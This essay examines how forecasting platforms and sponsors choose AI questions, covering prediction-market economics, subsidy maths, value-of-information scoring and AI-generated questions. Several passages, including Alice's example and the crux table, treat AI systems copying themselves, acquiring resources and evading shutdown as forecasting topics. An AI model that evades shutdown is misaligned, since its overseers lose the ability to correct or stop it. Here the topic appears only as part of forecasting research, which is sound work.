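Play money doesn't solve the problem of betting on extinction. A reader commenting under *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* had seen people treat bets against extinction as "free internet points".

### Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people trade on events with real money. Kalshi is federally regulated in the US and writes the terms of its own contracts. Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency, and holders of a separate digital token vote on disputed results. Both need questions that people want to trade on, so they are the closest examples of forecasting platforms without funding from safety-oriented philanthropy.

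In 2025 both exchanges regularly listed markets on which company's AI model would lead a public ranking at the end of the month. This question suits an exchange because it resolves quickly from a public source, the companies are famous, and a new model can change the price overnight. It is also rather narrow, since it doesn't cover whether any of the models are safe or whether an employer is using one to reject job applicants.

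Questions about distant events are much less attractive to traders, even leaving extinction aside. Suppose a market will resolve at the end of 2040, 14 years from now, and pays no interest on stakes. A dollar in a savings account earning 4% a year would grow to $1.73 by then. A trader who is certain the answer is "no" would therefore pay at most about 58 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if they are right. The market could show a 42% chance of "yes", and that trader would have no financial reason to correct it.

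In a market on extinction, people who correctly bet that it would happen could never collect their winnings, so the price could also be wrong in the opposite direction. Readers couldn't tell from the price which effect was stronger.

Exchanges also have little reason to list questions about local or gradual harms, such as a rise in wrongful benefit refusals. If a count of the exchanges' AI markets found almost nothing on discrimination or privacy, Metaculus's sponsors would look less responsible for the similar gap on Metaculus. But the count wouldn't rule out their influence, because traders' tastes could produce the gap on the exchanges while sponsors' priorities produce the one on Metaculus.

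### Paying for liquidity

Nuño Sempere's proposal to fund each of 100 AI questions with $1 million would bring sponsors into this system. He cites Polymarket's market on whether JD Vance will win the 2028 presidential election, where about $5 million in trades had produced a public estimate of 20% to 30%. He would like similarly well-funded forecasts about AI, though he thinks a smaller sum spent on carefully chosen forecasting organisations would do more good.

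A market design by the economist Robin Hanson shows what such a sponsor would be buying. The sponsor funds an automatic dealer that is always willing to trade. Someone who moves the probability from p to q eventually receives:

- b·ln(q/p) if the answer is yes
- b·ln((1−q)/(1−p)) if the answer is no

A negative result is a loss, and b determines how much money it takes to move the price. Each payment is a difference in log score multiplied by b, so traders maximize their expected profit by moving the price to the probability they believe is correct.

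If a question starts at 50% and the sponsor is willing to lose up to $1 million, b is about $1.44 million. A trader who moves the price to 80% gains roughly $680,000 if the answer is yes and loses $1.32 million if it is no. If the true chance is 80%, the trader's expected profit is about $278,000, which the sponsor pays for a better forecast. Polymarket matches buyers with sellers instead of using this kind of dealer, so the sums would be different there.

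The subsidy rewards accurate forecasts whichever way a question resolves, even if the sponsor hopes for a frightening answer, which is an advantage over paying a sympathetic panel. But it wouldn't make the selection of the 100 questions more neutral, and the extra money could make those questions much more visible than unsubsidised ones.

Sempere also wants forecasters to know beforehand which decision their answer will inform, because they work harder on questions that matter to someone. This would make a sponsor's interest easier to see, but it would also favour questions from organisations that already have money and decisions to make. Most of the commissioned AI questions on other platforms came from such organisations.

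| Platform | Who pays | Who writes the questions | Who resolves them | What is disclosed | AI questions that result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | Clients and sponsors, including Open Philanthropy | Hypermind with partners or clients | Hypermind | Funder named for the 2021 contest, but many contracts may be unpublished | Benchmarks, computing power, research and markets |
| Good Judgment | Clients, including Open Philanthropy | The sponsor's analyst, for the AI risk review | Nobody yet for the review, public results for contest questions | Fee, funder and individual reviews | AGI and catastrophe for the sponsor, contests on the public site |
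| INFER and RAND | US government clients and RAND, with seed money from Open Philanthropy | Platform staff with researchers and officials | Platform staff | Seed funder named, some government clients unnamed | Chinese chips, export controls and national competitiveness |
| Existential risk tournament | Open Philanthropy and other funders of the institute | The institute, with one documented restriction from funders | Public data in the short term, other participants' forecasts in the long term | General grants, recruitment and the funders' restriction | Catastrophe, extinction and nearer signs of progress |
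| Manifold | Users and anyone who adds a subsidy | Any user | Usually the question's author | The author's username and the terms | Almost anything, including vague questions |
| Kalshi | Traders | The exchange | The exchange | Contract terms and prices | Rankings of AI models and other short-term events |
| Polymarket | Traders, plus any sponsor who adds liquidity | The exchange, with suggestions from users | Token holders, if there is a dispute | Market terms, prices and trades | Rankings of AI models and other short-term events |

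## How could questions be chosen so that no sponsor's view decides them?

Sponsors and the people they hire have mostly used their own judgement to pick AI questions, so outsiders have to guess at their motives. As alternatives, the Forecasting Research Institute has scored questions by how much a forecaster would learn from the answer, and has had people who disagree about AI look for questions together. AI systems can now also write thousands of questions.

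### Scoring a question before anyone forecasts on it

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the person's probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for an event that could happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The event had to be at least 10% likely, to discourage dramatic but remote scenarios. The interviewer then asked for further events by about 2050 and 2070. The resulting chain of events and probabilities is called a conditional tree. The institute's staff wrote 75 forecasting questions from these interviews.

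To rank questions, the institute used "value of information": how much better forecasters expect to do on the final question once they know the answer to an earlier one. It measures this with the log score, as Metaculus does. An honest forecast of p has an expected score of:

p·ln p + (1−p)·ln(1−p)

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of Alice, who thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Her expected score for this forecast is −0.500. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

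| Does AI show this by 2030? | Alice's probability | Her new forecast of catastrophe | Her new expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35% | 28% | −0.593 |
| No | 65% | 15.7% | −0.435 |

The two new scores, weighted by their probabilities, average −0.490, so the answer is worth 0.010 to her. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would raise her score to zero, a gain of 0.500. The question therefore has about 2% of the highest possible value, which was a fairly good result in the institute's studies.

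Suppose another event would raise Alice's forecast to 90%, but she gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance. That question is worth about 0.001 to her, roughly a ninth as much, because she will almost certainly learn nothing from it.

### Nine times as informative, according to eight people

Superforecasters rated 13 of the interview questions and ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, the average interview question was nine times as informative as the average popular one (p = .025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, it was eleven times as informative, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = .10).

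The superforecasters gave their highest score, 6.34% of the maximum, to a question about AI killing large numbers of people and governments responding badly. "Human-machine intelligence parity", apparently the question whose definition Narayanan and Kapoor called watered down, scored 0.14%. Popular questions about AI-made films and chess scored 0.00%.

Only eight people gave these ratings, and only seven of them rated most of the popular questions, so one enthusiast can raise an average a lot. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that one of the top questions owed much to a single very high rating, and that for every question at least one person would have learned little or nothing. Even with a low p-value, the group isn't representative, because all eight put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had recently spent weeks debating the subject.

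The comparison also favoured the interview questions. The same eight people had already quickly rated all 75, and those ratings helped decide which ones reached the final survey. The popular questions were chosen for their popularity, and the Metaculus and Manifold users who wrote them weren't trying to make them informative about extinction, so a large gap is unsurprising.

The ratings also depended heavily on who gave them. Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated some of the same questions. They ranked the parity question third out of 13, while the superforecasters ranked it twelfth. The experts gave a score of 14.71% to a question about whether the world would still lack a safe AGI by 2070, and the superforecasters gave it 0.37%. A sponsor could therefore get the list it wanted by choosing the judges.

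Choosing the final question gives a sponsor even more control. The institute scored every question by how much it helped predict human extinction, so a question about wrongful benefit refusals would score close to zero unless its answer helped predict extinction. If the final question were instead how many people will wrongly lose benefits by 2035, most questions about AI takeover would score close to zero.

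Less predictably, both groups gave the top score among questions resolving by 2030 to one about AI systems shutting people out of bank accounts, elections, housing or jobs. These are close to the subjects critics want platforms to cover. The question's thresholds are high (one is 5% of a country's citizens losing legal access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year), and it scored well only because its answer would be evidence about the risk of extinction. Still, measuring a question's value can bring in subjects that a sponsor worried about catastrophe might not think of.

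Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and the institute found its experts through recommendations from "our funders and our networks". Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction from AI above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. One of the 75 questions was about whether Carlsmith, the Open Philanthropy analyst, would say he was at least 90% confident that a certain kind of AI existed. If he was unavailable, a panel nominated by Open Philanthropy researchers would decide. The institute left this question out of those it posted on Metaculus and Manifold.

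### A rough count of the platforms' questions

For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues also sorted 265 existing AI questions by subject. All were due to resolve in 2027 or later, and about 95% came from Metaculus and Manifold.

| Subject | Questions from the interviews | Questions on platforms |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities and investment | 36% | 48% |
| Society, politics and the economy | 24% | 33% |
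| Alignment | 20% | 12% |
| Harms from AI | 20% | 7% |

The percentages are shares of all the labels applied, since one question could have several. The platforms had few questions about alignment or harm compared with what worried experts wanted to know. This is the opposite of what one would expect if Open Philanthropy's money had filled the platforms with questions about danger by about 2023. But the count combines Metaculus with Manifold and doesn't separate commissioned questions from unpaid ones. "Harms" also covers everything from financial losses to mass deaths, so the count can't show whether discrimination or privacy got much attention.

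### Making opponents look for questions together

The institute held an eight-week discussion between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to explain why they disagreed. Participants had to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change the minds of people who disagree, and most of these had to resolve by 2030. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which both summarised the opposing view and then looked for cruxes. By the end, the median probability given to an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

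Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for questions. The staff picked 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated what each answer would be worth to the median member of each group, as a share of the maximum.

| Question, resolving by 2030 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk? | 2.43% | 0% |
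| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will superforecasters be over 90% sure that a technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |
| Will the US government require testing of AI before release? | 0% | 0% |
| Will the US economy grow by an average of at least 4% a year? | 0% | 0% |

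This protects against a one-sided list because each side can see which questions wouldn't change the other's view. A sponsor who consulted only the worried group would probably have chosen the question about alignment researchers, though the answer wouldn't have changed the typical sceptic's view. The last two rows are also useful, because both cover common subjects in debates about AI and a platform might well have commissioned them as cruxes without checking that they were.

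The best shared crux was whether evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find such abilities. Answering it would close only about 5% of the gap between worried and sceptical participants. In one typical pair, the worried participant put the risk at 22.9% and the sceptic at 0.2%. They would end up about 30 percentage points apart if evaluators found these abilities and about 19 if they didn't. Both thought evaluators were more likely not to find them, so on average they expected to disagree slightly less.

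These measurements are fragile because a question's score can depend on how long people think about it. The worried group spent ten minutes forecasting how likely they would consider a catastrophe if AI killed people in two separate and increasingly deadly incidents, and their median answer was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, which was below their initial estimate.

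Open Philanthropy, which had paid for the project and helped to recruit the worried side, also suggested reading for the sceptics. The preparatory reading the institute asked them to do included essays by Holden Karnofsky, the funder's co-founder. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk, one of whom was from Open Philanthropy. This was reasonable, because critics of the earlier existential risk tournament had suspected that superforecasters didn't understand the case for concern. But it meant that the sponsor helped to educate only one side, though the sceptics hardly changed their minds.

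The two sides also disagreed about the answer to a question the institute had already chosen. Nobody represented the view that discrimination or surveillance deserves the attention instead, and many sceptics considered even a 1% risk of catastrophe high. To test the choice of subject, an organiser could ask safety researchers and civil-rights researchers to divide 100 question slots in a tournament between them. There is no known example of this in AI forecasting.

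### Letting an AI system write the questions

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the forecasting company FutureSearch. The system started from 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. AI agents searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents graded the drafts, and the system kept only those with top marks for quality, clarity and how easily an AI could check the answer. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions.

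An estimated 96% of the system's questions were verifiable and unambiguous, compared with about 92% on Metaculus. The estimate comes from a forecaster who checked 100 questions and found three that should have been annulled. With a sample that small, the true share of bad questions could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus. Other forecasters reviewed 149 questions and accepted only about three quarters. They called 17% trivial or uninteresting and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

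People chose the starting texts and wrote the instructions for the system that produced the 1,499 questions, though no person picked the questions one by one. When the researchers sorted the questions into 12 topics, the largest was regulation and policy, and none of the topics was AI. They explain that starting from the news favours current affairs over science and technology. Given 2,500 articles about AI laboratories, the same system would have produced a very different list, and every question on it could have passed the same checks.

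Other systems have the same feature. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives a model a news article and prompts it to write questions whose answers appear in the article, so newspaper editors indirectly choose the subjects. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses a prompt that requests about 50 questions with a 24-hour horizon, which rules out useful questions about AI in 2040.

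The filters also favour some subjects over others. FutureSearch's agents had trouble confirming that an obscure event had not happened, because finding no report of it online proves little. A question about wrongful benefit refusals in one city would run into this problem, and into a similar one under Metaculus's 15-minute rule for resolving questions.

Coefficient Giving supported the work. Bosse and colleagues suggest that future versions could concentrate on subjects such as biosecurity, AI development or geopolitical stability, and the first two are among the funder's priorities. Nothing suggests that the funder influenced the 1,499 questions, which contain so little about AI that a funder trying to shape AI questions would have gained little from them.

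Automation makes the selection easier to inspect. Anyone can read a published prompt and list of sources, rerun the system with different sources and compare the results, whereas an editor's reasons for rejecting a question are usually private. People with different views could agree on the sources, generate several thousand questions about AI and publish a random sample. A sponsor might still influence the choice of sources but couldn't remove an individual question it disliked.

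### When forecasts cost almost nothing

Alexander says that before AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters, hiring a team of superforecasters cost thousands of dollars and took weeks. He estimates that general chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. The lower cost of AI forecasts helps groups that have no philanthropic funding to pay for a crowd of forecasters.

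Somebody who wanted an alarming forecast could put 200 versions of a question to an AI system and publish only the five most alarming answers. Doing this with human forecasters would have taken a great deal of money, and hundreds of people would have seen the unpublished versions. A sponsor could guard against suspicion that it had done this by publishing its full list of questions before asking for any forecasts, and then publishing every answer.

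AI forecasters are also weaker at the forecasts needed to choose good questions. The value of information depends on conditional forecasts, such as Alice's estimate of catastrophe if AI learns to evade shutdown. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI systems probably still trail the best superforecasters. Both people and AI systems are also weak at forecasting progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems with $1 million prizes, by the end of the year, but AI has since solved one.

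### Disclosure, open calls and independent boards

The institute's two studies disclose their funding well. Both name Open Philanthropy on the first page and explain how it helped with recruitment. McCaslin and colleagues also published their survey data and the questions that scored badly, so a critic can recalculate the rankings or look for missing subjects. By contrast, Metaculus didn't mention who had paid for Arb's list in its introduction to the Future of AI series. A reader who knows about the sponsor can discount the list, but disclosure doesn't add the questions that someone else would have asked.

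An open call for questions can add subjects, though which ones depends on who hears about it. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 contest let one blog's readers, rather than outside sponsors, choose the subjects. The advisers on Metaculus's labour hub were more varied, but their subject was already settled. A call aimed at trade unions, privacy lawyers and welfare charities would do more to change the list of subjects, if somebody paid to turn their concerns into precise questions.

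No forecasting platform is known to have an independent board that chooses its AI questions. The closest example is the advisory board for the tournament Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, and most of its members came from OpenAI or AI safety research.

A useful board would include people who disagree about which effects of AI matter. Sponsors could propose questions but not veto them, and the board would publish the proposals it rejected. The board would also need control over the choice of subject. If a philanthropy pays only for a tournament on catastrophic risk, even an independent board can't spend the money on questions about AI in benefit offices. The funding would have to come from sponsors with different priorities, each accepting that the board might spend that sponsor's share on somebody else's questions.
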